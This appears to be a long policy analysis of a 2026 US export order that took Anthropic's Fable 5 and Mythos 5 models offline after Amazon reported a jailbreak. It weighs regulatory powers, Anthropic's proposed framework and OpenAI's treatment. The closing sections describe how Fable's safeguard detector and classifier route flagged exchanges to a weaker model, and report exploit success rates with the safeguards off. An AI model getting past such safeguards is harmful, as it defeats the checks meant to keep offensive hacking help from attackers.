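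3. The staff who ran the test can take a disagreement to the regulator without asking their managers. Boeing's engineers needed this, and Braithwaite would have made it a legal duty.
4. The company has a record of reporting its own bad news. Anthropic's admission of late and incomplete tests in 2024 counts in its favour, even though it loosened the rule at the same time.

A company's safety claim also deserves more weight when it goes against the company's interests. When a manufacturer says its aircraft shouldn't fly, nobody needs to check before grounding it. For the same reason, Amodei's warning about autonomous weapons, which went against his company's commercial interests, deserved more weight than his assurance about the jailbreak, which served them. Even a warning isn't conclusive, though, since a company can gain attention by calling its product dangerous.

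All this assumes that the regulator can understand the evidence. An official who can't follow a technical report must either accept its conclusion or ignore it, and so can't give it weight without deferring to it. At the FAA, a few dozen staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work. AI regulators will find it hard to hire enough experts to do better, because, as Karpf notes, Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. The government has to pay for its own experts if it wants to use the companies' knowledge without depending on their judgment.

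The careful developer should still be rewarded for its year of testing, and the best reward is probably a faster decision. A regulator who receives a complete, well-organised file can check the doubtful parts and answer in days, while a developer with no file has to wait for the regulator to run every test itself. If a company's file proves misleading, its next model should go to the back of the queue.

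## The case against giving any agency power to block AI models

Even a regulator who reads a developer's file quickly can refuse to let the model go on sale. Some critics think no official should have that power. They regard both Anthropic's request for a blocking power and the June order as mistakes, and unlike Anthropic, they never asked for such a power.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute wrote the fullest version of this view two days after the order, in Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* The title refers to a suggestion by Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, to license frontier models the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses drugs. Thierer and Chilson opposed that, but they think the June order was worse, because a drug company at least knows which trials the FDA wants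 to see. They compare the order to the FDA telling everyone, without warning or explanation, to stop drinking milk.

Opponents of giving an agency this power expect unexplained orders to slow every developer's releases. Every model, like all software, has flaws that its developer must patch later. If officials may pull a model over one flaw and don't say which flaws count, developers won't know what to test for, so they can't protect themselves by testing more and can only wait.

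Something like this happened in June. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that officials with no safety standard would say "no" to every request to release a powerful model (quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*). Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, described "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). That was an exaggeration, since Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, within days of Khan's remark (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's Fable model is back*). The delay seems to have affected the most powerful models, which were also the ones defenders wanted.

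Thierer and Chilson end by asking Congress for a statute with "clear standards and transparent procedures", which is close to what Anthropic says it wants. They disagree with Anthropic over whether a developer should need permission before a release. They don't say what officials could do under their statute about a model that turned out to be dangerous. If the statute gave officials no power to act, they would use export law again in the next emergency, but any such power would probably closely resemble a power to block models.

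### Judging models or judging uses

Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud-storage company Box, argues that officials who judge models instead of uses will always have to make subjective calls about risk. The jailbreak in Amazon's report is a good example, at least as Anthropic described it. A bank's security staff might ask a model every day to read some code and fix the flaws. A thief who wanted to rob the bank might make the same request, and could get the same answer. An official who decides whether the model may go on sale has to guess how millions of strangers will use such answers, whereas a court trying a hacker has a defendant, a victim and some evidence of what happened.

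The argument against a blocking power can be built from there:

1. Nobody can estimate closely how much harm a general-purpose model will do, because that depends on its users.
2. So the law can't turn the decision into a measurement, and must leave officials room for judgment.
3. Where officials have room for judgment, politics gets in.
4. So no official should have the power to block a model.

The first two steps of the argument are fairly well supported. In an essay of 30 November, Dario Amodei proposed letting the government block models that pose an "unacceptable risk" to the public. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026) points out that he didn't define the phrase. He did ask for a "well-defined administrative process" around the decision, but the people following that process would still have to judge which risks are unacceptable. Legislators could set a test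 and a passing score, but choosing the test would also require judgment.

The third step is the weakest, although plenty of evidence supports it. In May the president was about to sign an order setting up voluntary reviews of new models. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, after a few last-minute calls, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026). By August officials had a framework for those reviews. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) quotes reporting that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta had worried that Anthropic and OpenAI would talk the White House into tighter restrictions. They argued for open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and the framework reportedly does not cover those models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes a fear that officials with a licensing power would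 refuse models they considered "woke", or would trade approval for favours.

But the political influence observed here so far occurred without a statute, when a phone call could change the result because there was no written procedure for reaching it. To support a ban on all blocking powers, critics need to show that politics also influences decisions made under written procedures, and that this influence goes uncorrected. Such influence does occur. In 2011 the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA when it was ready to let a morning-after pill be sold over the counter without an age limit. In 2013 a federal judge found that her decision was politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, and he ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions. He could do this because the FDA had a legal standard to apply and a record of the evidence. However, his ruling came sixteen months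 after her decision, and an AI model may be obsolete after that long.

Safety regulation does not have to ruin an industry either. David Sacks says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune (2026) answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety rules.

The fourth step doesn't follow even if the first three are true, because it assumes that officials won't block models unless they are given the power to. In June, Howard Lutnick blocked two models even though Congress had passed none of Anthropic's proposals.

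Levie's alternative also has a gap, because courts punish misuse only after it has happened, and only if they can reach the culprit. A hacker may live in a country that won't hand him over. Making developers liable for damage also works mostly afterwards. That is good enough for crowbars but not for smallpox virus, which governments keep locked up before anyone can misuse it. Reason's *Don’t blame AI labs for what hackers do with their tools* (2026) calls a "federal power grab" the wrong response even to a major attack, but whether that is right depends on how bad the attack could be.

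The critics have a stronger argument about models outside an American agency's control. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and Kahn notes that the most capable open models come from China. He expects that within months one of them will match Mythos's ability to build working attacks. An American agency could block Claude, but that would only delay the threat. How much a few months' delay helps depends on how defenders use the time, and the block would keep them from using the model too.

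### Self-serving regulation

Nick Gillespie, writing in the libertarian magazine *Reason* on 24 June, instead questioned AI companies' motives for seeking regulation. He recalled how Mark Zuckerberg came round to regulation in 2018. Zuckerberg openly acknowledged that larger companies would benefit, saying that one "inherently just has the resources" to follow more rules, while a smaller one might struggle. Gillespie put Anthropic and OpenAI in the same tradition and expected consumers to pay for it. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the same suspicion in December, when the companies were asking for regulation again.

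Zuckerberg's mechanism wouldn't work in quite the same way for Anthropic's proposals, because they exempt small developers, though they could still hurt its larger rivals. But the August lobbying shows that self-interest is no guide to who is right. Nvidia and Meta also stood to gain from the policy they preferred, so a selfish motive would discredit proposals not to regulate as much as proposals to regulate. Timothy Noah takes the worry about capture seriously but draws the opposite conclusion to *Reason*'s. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), he wants the government to regulate AI without letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules.

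Amodei called in September for AI companies to slow down together. *Reason*'s *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) also makes a practical suggestion, which is in its title. But a developer that would slow down if the others did isn't hypocritical to keep going while asking for regulation, because the others would continue if it stopped alone. The suggestion works better for things a company could do alone, such as disclosing more. *Reason* found an example in November, when METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and reported that the company had "redacted a majority of the evidence" it found most informative. Anthropic may have been keeping secrets from competitors, and METR did see the evidence, but it was withheld from the public, to whom Amodei says companies owe more disclosure.

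### Did advocacy or the lack of a law cause the order?

Thierer and Chilson blame Anthropic for heating up the debate. Others go further and say Anthropic brought the order on itself. Decker writes in *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* that the company's advocacy has "come back to bite it" and the rest of the industry. Just Security reported that Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's fear-mongering and added, "One reaps what one sows". If they are right, AI companies should stop asking for regulation.

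The opposite explanation is that officials improvised because they had no law designed for this purpose. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that, unless the government considers broader safety rules for AI, the Commerce Department may be able to do nothing except send "one-off, private directives". Its officials were already sending such letters about chips, so they had a method ready. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* had made a similar argument about an earlier White House request to Anthropic over Mythos, which was based on no specific authority or threshold. If this explanation is right, Congress should legislate, and people who block legislation are leaving these decisions to officials' discretion.

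The months before the order fit the second diagnosis fairly well. In January 2025 the new administration revoked a Biden order that required the Commerce Department to collect the results of developers' attempts to break their own models. That May, the department said it would rescind a published rule on exports of AI technology. The voluntary scheme that might have replaced some of this was still not operating when Lutnick sent his letter. Khan said that officials who dismissed the risks had done no preparatory work and hired no experts, which left an "almost vibes-based system".

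But the lack of a statute doesn't explain everything Lutnick did. As the same *Just Security* article says, the department could have published guidance on what the threat was, how to end it and whether other models posed it too. The lack of a statute also doesn't explain what happened in August, when officials had had two months to think. According to Techdirt, the White House decided not to publish its framework, classified the tests and wouldn't say which models were covered, so smaller developers that hadn't been invited to the briefing had to guess.

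If officials had improvised only because they had no law, they would presumably have welcomed one. In September the heads of the leading AI companies asked for rules, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither the president nor Congress was in a hurry to respond. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called a consensus on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year". Trump posted that the danger of AI was a hoax and that the only guardrail it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted by Shalev (2026) in *Trump rejects the AI rules the AIs themselves asked for*. His response suggests that officials relied on discretion partly by choice, not only because they had no law to follow.

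This strengthens the second diagnosis's policy conclusion, though it weakens the diagnosis as an excuse for officials. It also means that opponents of blocking powers need Congress to pass a statute too, one that forbids officials to use export law in this way.

### The inconsistency of deregulation's supporters

In July 2024 the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz said they were backing Trump partly because he had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. According to Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026), officials under Biden had sought agreements with developers to test models voluntarily. Horowitz compared that kind of caution to outlawing cars because someone might one day build an uncontrollable one that went 500 miles an hour.

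Two years later the government forced a leading model off the market. Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, wrote on 15 June that some of Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley were defending what they had warned against, while others were "conspicuously quiet". By the end of the month he had still found no public objection from Andreessen or Horowitz.

Silence is weak evidence of approval. One policy adviser told Politico that companies felt they were "walking on eggshells", for fear of attracting export controls themselves. Horowitz also said in 2024 that "when things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them", and he could argue that Mythos was such a thing. That is a respectable defence, but Anthropic could use the same one. And fear did not stop Andreessen from posting his jibe in March about people who had favoured government control. He had opposed that control,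 so by the standard of his own jibe he should have objected publicly in June, when the government imposed more of it than Biden ever attempted.

Sacks changed his position faster. In May he told Trump that even voluntary vetting might act as a licensing regime and slow releases, according to Politico as reported by Fortune (2026). About three weeks later he defended an order that imposed an actual licence. He could reasonably distinguish a standing scheme for every model from an emergency measure against one known flaw. But that distinction depends on the measure staying exceptional, and within two weeks officials were asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

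Executives who had supported deregulation complained, mostly anonymously. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, cites Politico's finding that executives at frontier companies considered the improvised controls more damaging than anything Biden had proposed and now wanted a formal framework. They could have wanted this without changing their preferences, if they had always preferred no rules to clear rules, and clear rules to case-by-case decisions by officials. Anthropic's first choice was clear rules, but it shared the executives' last choice.

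So the charge of hypocrisy fails against these executives for the same reason that it mostly failed against Anthropic, but they may still share responsibility for what officials do. SE Gyges argued that people who lobby for a power share the blame when officials foreseeably misuse it. If that is right, lobbying against rules also makes people partly to blame when officials foreseeably act without any.

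### Evidence that could separate the two diagnoses

The diagnoses are partly compatible because they can explain different things. Anthropic's warnings might explain why officials acted at all, and the lack of a law might explain why they acted by private letter. But officials may also have had other reasons to act. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) argued in May that models like Mythos had become too capable for any administration to ignore, however much it disliked regulation. Axios later attributed the shutdown to personality clashes, in a report that Willison (2026) recommended as the best collection of "behind-the-scenes gossip" on the affair.

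How officials treated other companies is the best evidence so far of why they acted against Anthropic. OpenAI talks about risk far less than Anthropic does, so if advocacy had been the main cause, officials should have left OpenAI alone. They didn't, which points towards the models' capability as the main cause. But officials asked OpenAI and ordered Anthropic. Anthropic's warnings, its quarrel with the Pentagon, or its refusal to withdraw Fable 5 when asked may explain the harsher treatment. A better test would be a company that had never warned anyone about risk, released an equally capable model and refused to withdraw it when asked. An order against that company would suggest that Anthropic's warnings had mattered little.

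Internal records would help explain why officials chose the letter. The second diagnosis would be much more likely if officials' messages from 12 June show that they looked for a narrower or more public measure and found that the law gave them none. It would be less likely if they never looked, or if they had a public measure available and preferred the letter. The messages might also show whether anyone cited Amodei's warnings as a reason to act, or only Amazon's report.

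The last test would be whether officials used a statute once they had one. If Congress set a threshold and a procedure, and the next Commerce Secretary still sent a private letter, the lack of a law could not have been the main problem. Thierer and Chilson would have been right to fear the officials, and Congress would have to limit export law as well as write a safety law.

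## Did the June order match what Anthropic had asked for?

Thierer and Chilson oppose both Anthropic's proposal and the June order, but someone can oppose both without thinking they are the same. SE Gyges thinks they are the same and, in *Did Anthropic ask for this?*, goes through two sentences of Dario Amodei's 10 June essay and concludes that the company got what it requested "letter for letter and word for word".

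In those sentences, Anthropic asks for a blocking power and briefly states the conditions on it. They summarise the Advanced AI Framework, a longer document that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, but Gyges treats them as the whole request. The table compares the sentences and the framework with what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did two days later.

| What Anthropic proposed | What happened in June | Gyges's reading | Match |
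|---|---|---|---|
| A power to block or deter dangerous models | Lutnick required a licence for all foreign access, and both models went offline | Met | Yes |
| Coverage of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from developers with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | The letter named two models and gave no threshold | Not discussed | Anthropic qualifies, but officials applied no such rule |
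| Four risks: offensive cyber operations, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three | Officials spoke of a cyber jailbreak, and the letter cited foreign military intelligence | Met, since the risk was cyber | Yes on the subject, disputed on the size |
| Assessment by a qualified third party | Amazon reported a jailbreak and the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed it | Met by Amazon | Not by Amazon, possibly by the government |
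| A determination that the risk is unacceptable | A private letter without detailed reasons | Met | In form only |
| Civil penalties that grow with global revenue | A threat of civil and criminal penalties under export law | Not discussed | No |
| Protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions | The ordinary right to sue | Met by the courts | No |

### Blocking, recalling and fining

Gyges is right about the central clause, and the full documents strengthen the point. The essay says that the release of an unsafe model should be "blocked or reversed". Under the framework, an agency could seek to fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it had corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already on sale. So when Anthropic protested on 12 June against the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users, it was objecting to a remedy it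 had proposed that week. Anthropic can't rule out recalls altogether, though it can argue that this case was not extreme.

The order matches Anthropic's proposal less well on whom it restricted. The proposal treats a dangerous model as dangerous no matter who uses it. Lutnick's letter applied only to foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have gone on using a jailbroken Fable 5. A limit on foreigners makes more sense against foreign spies than against jailbreaks, and the rule Lutnick cited is about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown calls its use against every foreign person in the world unprecedented. But officials had wanted the model taken down for everyone, and it was, so on this point the order differed from the proposal more in its wording than in its effect.

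Anthropic is far above the financial thresholds in its own framework, and nobody doubts that its newest models are above the computing threshold, so a law built on the framework would have covered Fable 5. The thresholds would also let every other developer work out whether the law covers it, which the June letter did not. Mayer Brown points out that export law has a holding category for emerging technologies, in which the Commerce Department could publish the technical features that worry it. So even without a new statute, officials could have turned their concern into something like a general rule.

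The clause on penalties matters least, because Anthropic obeyed and nobody fined it. The framework proposes civil penalties for developers that skip the required tests, publish no safety framework or fail to report incidents. The penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, so that a very large firm couldn't treat them as a cost of doing business. Export law allows harsher penalties, including up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations, which Anthropic can reasonably say it did not ask for.

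### The kind of risk and the size of it

Gyges argues that the clause is met because Amazon's report concerned cybersecurity, which is on Amodei's list. Gyges is right about the subject, but the framework covers only catastrophic cyber risks, and it recommends a definition in line with California's SB 53. That law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

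A cyberattack can easily be that bad. The NotPetya malware did about $10 billion of damage in 2017, by the White House's estimate. Fable 5 plausibly met the definition if officials were right that the workaround unlocked the underlying model's full hacking abilities, but it fell far short if Anthropic was right that the technique turned up a few minor flaws that weaker models could also find. Amodei's essay sets a vaguer bar, "unacceptable risks", which leaves officials more discretion. Even by that standard, it's hard to see why a risk already available from other models on sale should be unacceptable in this one.

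### Amazon as the third party

Amodei's essay allows two kinds of assessor, a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Gyges proposes Amazon as an assessor because it is a serious government contractor that officials already trust with sensitive work. But the framework requires evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer, which makes Amazon a particularly unsuitable choice. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. It also sells access to Claude through its cloud business and builds its own models that compete with Claude.

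Gyges could answer that applying the test here doesn't serve its purpose. Rules about financial interests exist mainly to prevent lenient reports, and the framework identifies a risk that developers will shop around for the least demanding evaluator. Amazon's report wasn't lenient. It put a large investment at risk, and Anthropic can hardly dismiss an unfavourable report because Amazon had a motive to write a favourable one. As a competitor, Amazon also had a motive to write an unfavourable one, but $13 billion is a lot to risk for a few weeks' disruption to a rival.

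A better reason to doubt that Amazon filled this role is that it did a different job. An evaluator under the framework reads the developer's unredacted risk report, questions the developer about its models and safeguards, and publishes a review that says whether it agrees with the developer's overall assessment of the risk. Amazon's researchers found a way past some safeguards within two days of the launch. Amazon was like an airline that finds a cracked bolt in a new aircraft and calls the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency should take the call seriously and may have to ground the fleet that evening, even though the airline hasn't assessed the aircraft as a whole.

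Amazon's chief executive had also warned the Treasury Secretary about every other frontier model. If that warning counts as the third party's assessment, it covered the whole industry, and officials acted on the part about Anthropic.

The government is a stronger candidate for assessor than Amazon. Amodei accepts a public agency in that role, and the framework says that ideally an agency would be able to do the job. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler seemed to be describing a government assessment when he told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global reported. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, and said that the government makes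 its own independent assessments.

That statement describes what the government does in general and leaves open whether anyone at CAISI had tried Amazon's technique on Fable 5 before the letter went out that Friday afternoon. The NSA did review Amazon's findings, but reviewing a report is a weaker check than testing the model. The agency also wasn't disinterested. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that it was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was on sale, though it may still have judged the model correctly.

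If a government test record from that week exists, this clause was nearly met, at least in Amodei's looser version. Officials could settle the matter by showing the record to a congressional committee in private.

### Whether the letter was a determination

Amodei's clause requires somebody to determine that the risk is unacceptable. Lutnick did so, at least in form, because the export rule he used applies where there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence, which is almost Amodei's phrase. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave such a finding some factual basis.

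But according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary. He cited the laws, required a licence "until further notice", and explained how to apply for one, but an applicant would have to guess what objection to answer.

A decision without reasons can still be a determination. Juries never explain their verdicts, and we accept them. We do so largely because the accused has sat through the trial, heard the evidence and had a chance to answer it. In June the explanations came after the decision, in pieces, from different people:

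- David Sacks wrote that there was a jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it.
- A source told Albergotti that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos.
- A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.
- Another official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level of capability, as Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon*, reported.

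All of these could be true at once, but they call for different remedies. A new filter might stop the jailbreak but do nothing about Chinese spies. It also wouldn't repair a damaged relationship or make the underlying model less capable. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations, so if that was the real worry, the company was working on the wrong problem. The press also reported that officials wanted safeguards nobody could get round, which many security experts say no developer can build.

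Six days after the order, even members of Congress had to rely on public accounts and conversations with experts for their understanding of its legal form, which they set out in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

The controls ended in exchange for a new filter and promises of cooperation, which suggests that the jailbreak and the loss of trust were the main reasons for them. That inference is reasonable, but a company shouldn't have to infer the reasons for controls from the terms for lifting them.

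### Courts as the safeguard

Gyges calls the clause on favouritism and arbitrary decisions the only difficult part of the paragraph. The answer offered is that protection already exists in the courts, where Amodei is as free as anyone to tell a judge that officials have treated him unfairly. The framework, which Gyges overlooks, goes further. It offers several safeguards as options that legislators could combine:

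1. The agency could not impose a remedy itself and would have to sue for one. If a catastrophe were imminent, the law might fast-track the case, or let the agency act provisionally and reverse the measure after a set period unless a court upheld it.
2. The agency could act only on violations listed in the law, and never on its own view of the risk.
3. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards and disregard anything about a developer except its model's test record and dangerous capabilities. The developer could challenge a remedy through a fast-tracked court review.

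The listed violations are narrow. A developer is in violation if it hasn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations, if its evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result, or if the evaluator had too little time or access. The remaining violation, which is the most relevant to the June order, occurs when the developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with the safeguards working.

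Since much of this protection depends on the courts, Gyges is closer to the truth than Anthropic's defenders might like. The difference is who has to go to court and what happens until the judge rules. Police who need a warrant must persuade a judge before they search your house. If they could search first and leave you to sue afterwards, a court would still be involved, but few people would call that the same protection. The June block took effect at once and had no end date, and Anthropic would have had to sue to lift it, assuming a court could review such an order at all.

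The limit to listed violations would have ruled out Kessler's defence, because the agency could not have acted on "our evaluation". But the limit is awkward for Anthropic too. Anthropic thought Amazon's jailbreak minor, and an independent evaluator working to a regular schedule might not have looked at it for months. However bad the jailbreak was, there would have been no violation and no ground for an order until somebody other than the agency called the risk catastrophic. A reader who shares Amodei's fears about AI shouldn't want that. A sensible legislature would probably drop this option and keep the others.

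Because the essay requires some safeguards but no specific one, Anthropic can't say that Lutnick ignored a particular protection it had insisted on. The company can still object that the order came with none of them, since any reading of "there must be protective measures" requires at least one.

### Whether officials owed Anthropic safeguards that existed only in a proposal

Lutnick had no obligation to Anthropic under its framework, because Congress hadn't passed it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported on the day the framework came out that its ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Any duties of fairness or procedure that officials had toward the company came from existing law. A complaint by Anthropic that the government had broken a bargain would fail, because the two had never made one.

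But Gyges's argument relies on the same proposal. If you offer your house for $400,000 and a stranger moves in without paying, he can't defend himself by saying that you wanted somebody to live there and that the price was only a proposal. If the proposal is evidence of what Anthropic accepted, its conditions count too, and if it isn't, the company never consented to anything. The proposal doesn't impose any duty on Lutnick, but it settles what Anthropic had and hadn't asked for, which is the question Gyges raised.

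Officials could have met most of the conditions. They could have asked a court to confirm the order, set an expiry date or published a standard for other developers. But nobody could have met the requirement for independent evaluators on 12 June. Anthropic admits that a mature profession of them doesn't yet exist, and its plan would give developers six months after the law passed to engage an evaluator. It's unfair to blame officials who believed that they faced an emergency for not consulting one.

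### Was Anthropic singled out?

The framework's demand for consistent treatment is the hardest to check, because it depends on motives. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

Gyges, who regards the Pentagon's conduct earlier in the year as a political power grab, thinks June was different. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, led the talks and said nothing in public about Anthropic being "woke", and officials used a power the government clearly has. The calls give this view some support. Cai and Haslett name seven officials who took part, and none worked for Pete Hegseth, although the NSA belongs to his department.

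The NSA's earlier campaign for export controls complicates the official account, because it suggests that part of the government wanted them before there was any jailbreak. Amazon's report may have been more an opportunity to issue the order than the reason for it. But the campaign also weakens the theory that the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute, because the NSA was reportedly worried about security, specifically the spread of Mythos to a growing list of companies.

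Taken literally, Anthropic's proposal would bar officials from considering such distrust, because that distrust has nothing to do with a model's test results. That seems too strict. A bank supervisor is right to watch a bank more closely after it has surprised her. Officials who felt that Anthropic had surprised them over the Mythos list had a similar reason to be wary, though this didn't justify holding the company's refusal of a Pentagon contract against it. "Recklessness" could describe either grievance, which is another problem with leaving the reasons out of the letter.

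Comparing Anthropic's treatment with OpenAI's is more informative than examining motives, though the evidence is mixed. On 22 June, while both of Anthropic's models were still under export controls, OpenAI released an update of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. According to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%. OpenAI also announced wider partnerships with organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the European Union. Officials imposed no controls, and the White House didn't answer questions about why.

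This is the best evidence that officials treated Anthropic unequally. Mythos 5 had gone only to vetted partners, so officials can't explain the difference by pointing to general availability. OpenAI was also free to expand its work with foreign organisations, while Anthropic couldn't let its own foreign employees use Mythos. Still, one benchmark is weak evidence that two models are equally dangerous. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one and building an attack on it, and a lead of 1.8 points may mean very little. As far as anyone has reported, officials also hadn't been shown a jailbreak of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

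Three days later, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. OpenAI agreed. According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), the government had to clear customers before they could use the model. A source told CNN, in a report carried by Hiru News, that both OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos.

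The official who spoke to Axios in mid-June had said that any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. Less than two weeks later, a company on much better terms with the president had such a model, and officials did roughly what that official had said they would. An anonymous remark to a reporter is a poor substitute for a published rule, but it did state a general standard. Officials applied that standard to another company, which contradicts the claim that they cared only about Anthropic.

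Still, only Anthropic got a legal order. Officials can reply that they had also asked Anthropic before issuing the order, and one told Politico that the controls were "a last resort". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* repeats that remark. On that account, officials treated the companies differently because they gave different answers. But officials had also asked them for different things. OpenAI had to hold back a model that no ordinary customer was using yet, while Anthropic had to withdraw one that customers relied on, and at one point had 90 minutes to do it. The request to OpenAI was easier to accept, particularly for a company that had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused.

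In July, Kessler made the threat fairly plain when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary path. Yet when the limits on GPT-5.6 ended on 8 July, a White House official disputed that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying that no such permission is necessary, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The limits ended 12 days after OpenAI announced the limited release, whereas Fable 5 had been under controls for 18 days.

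OpenAI had asked for regulation too. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that on 2 June it published a plan for federal oversight of frontier AI. It wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to do the work, whereas the president's new order had put the NSA in charge of evaluating risks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still said that the order "gets the balance right". By the end of the month OpenAI was complying with the government's request but saying that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default", as quoted in WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Like Anthropic, it had supported oversight in principle and then objected to the form it took, though more quietly and without first refusing. If Anthropic lost the right to complain about regulation by asking for it, the same would apply to OpenAI.

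### How much of the request the order met

The order gave the government the power Anthropic had wanted it to have, over a company the proposal would have covered, on one of the four subjects the proposal named. But it had no published threshold, no independent evaluator and none of the suggested safeguards. Gyges's "word for word" is therefore wrong, though the order was closer to the proposal than Anthropic's statement of 12 June implied. Anthropic had no good grounds for objecting to recalls as such.

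Whether the order met some clauses depends on facts that only officials can supply. If CAISI or the NSA tested the jailbreak before Lutnick signed, the order had something close to an outside assessment behind it. If officials' messages show that they were thinking about Mythos and its users rather than the Pentagon, then the harsher treatment of Anthropic was probably even-handed enough. On the present evidence, officials acted against both companies because they feared the technology, and they were rougher with Anthropic at least partly because they distrusted the company.

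The biggest factual dispute is over how much of the model's hacking ability the jailbreak exposed. If it exposed most of that ability, Anthropic's remaining complaint is about procedure, and many people will feel that the company should be glad someone stopped it. If the jailbreak exposed almost none, the lack of procedure looks much more serious, because a qualified outsider could have found that out in a week of testing and told officials.

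## How dangerous was the model, and who was better placed to judge?

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one trained model with two sets of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which records the tests behind the June launch, a detector monitors the model's internal activity whenever somebody uses Fable 5. It passes anything suspicious to a classifier, a separate AI system that decides whether to block the exchange. If it does, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Fortune (2026) reported that in early data at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable.

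Anthropic's tests give some idea of how much the safeguards hold back. The company gave its models a set of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to build exploits, programs that use a flaw to make a computer do something it shouldn't. Mythos 5, with the safeguards off, built a working exploit in 88.4% of 250 trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. So a hacker who can't get past Fable's safeguards gets help about as good as Opus 4.8's, while one who gets completely past them has a tool that succeeds at this task ten times as often.

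Even without safeguards, the model has limits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, judged that the model could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside them. The model did not finish a harder simulation with basic defences, or one of an industrial control system. Anthropic put the model in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk because a large operation would still need human help.

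### What each side knew on 12 June

Amazon's researchers had found a way past one of Fable's safeguards. Officials and Anthropic agreed on that but disagreed about how much of the underlying model the bypass exposed.

Officials trusted Amazon as a source. People familiar with the matter told Axios that Amazon's report showed access to "portions" of Mythos that threatened national security, and that at least five other companies had called officials by Friday morning (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). The companies' calls count as separate pieces of evidence only if each company had found something itself rather than passing on the same report. Anthropic's understanding was that the government had received one potential jailbreak.

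The NSA's review is also hard to assess. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the agency concluded Fable's guardrails could be removed, but the White House official who spoke to Cai and Haslett said only that officials had consulted the agency about Amazon's findings.

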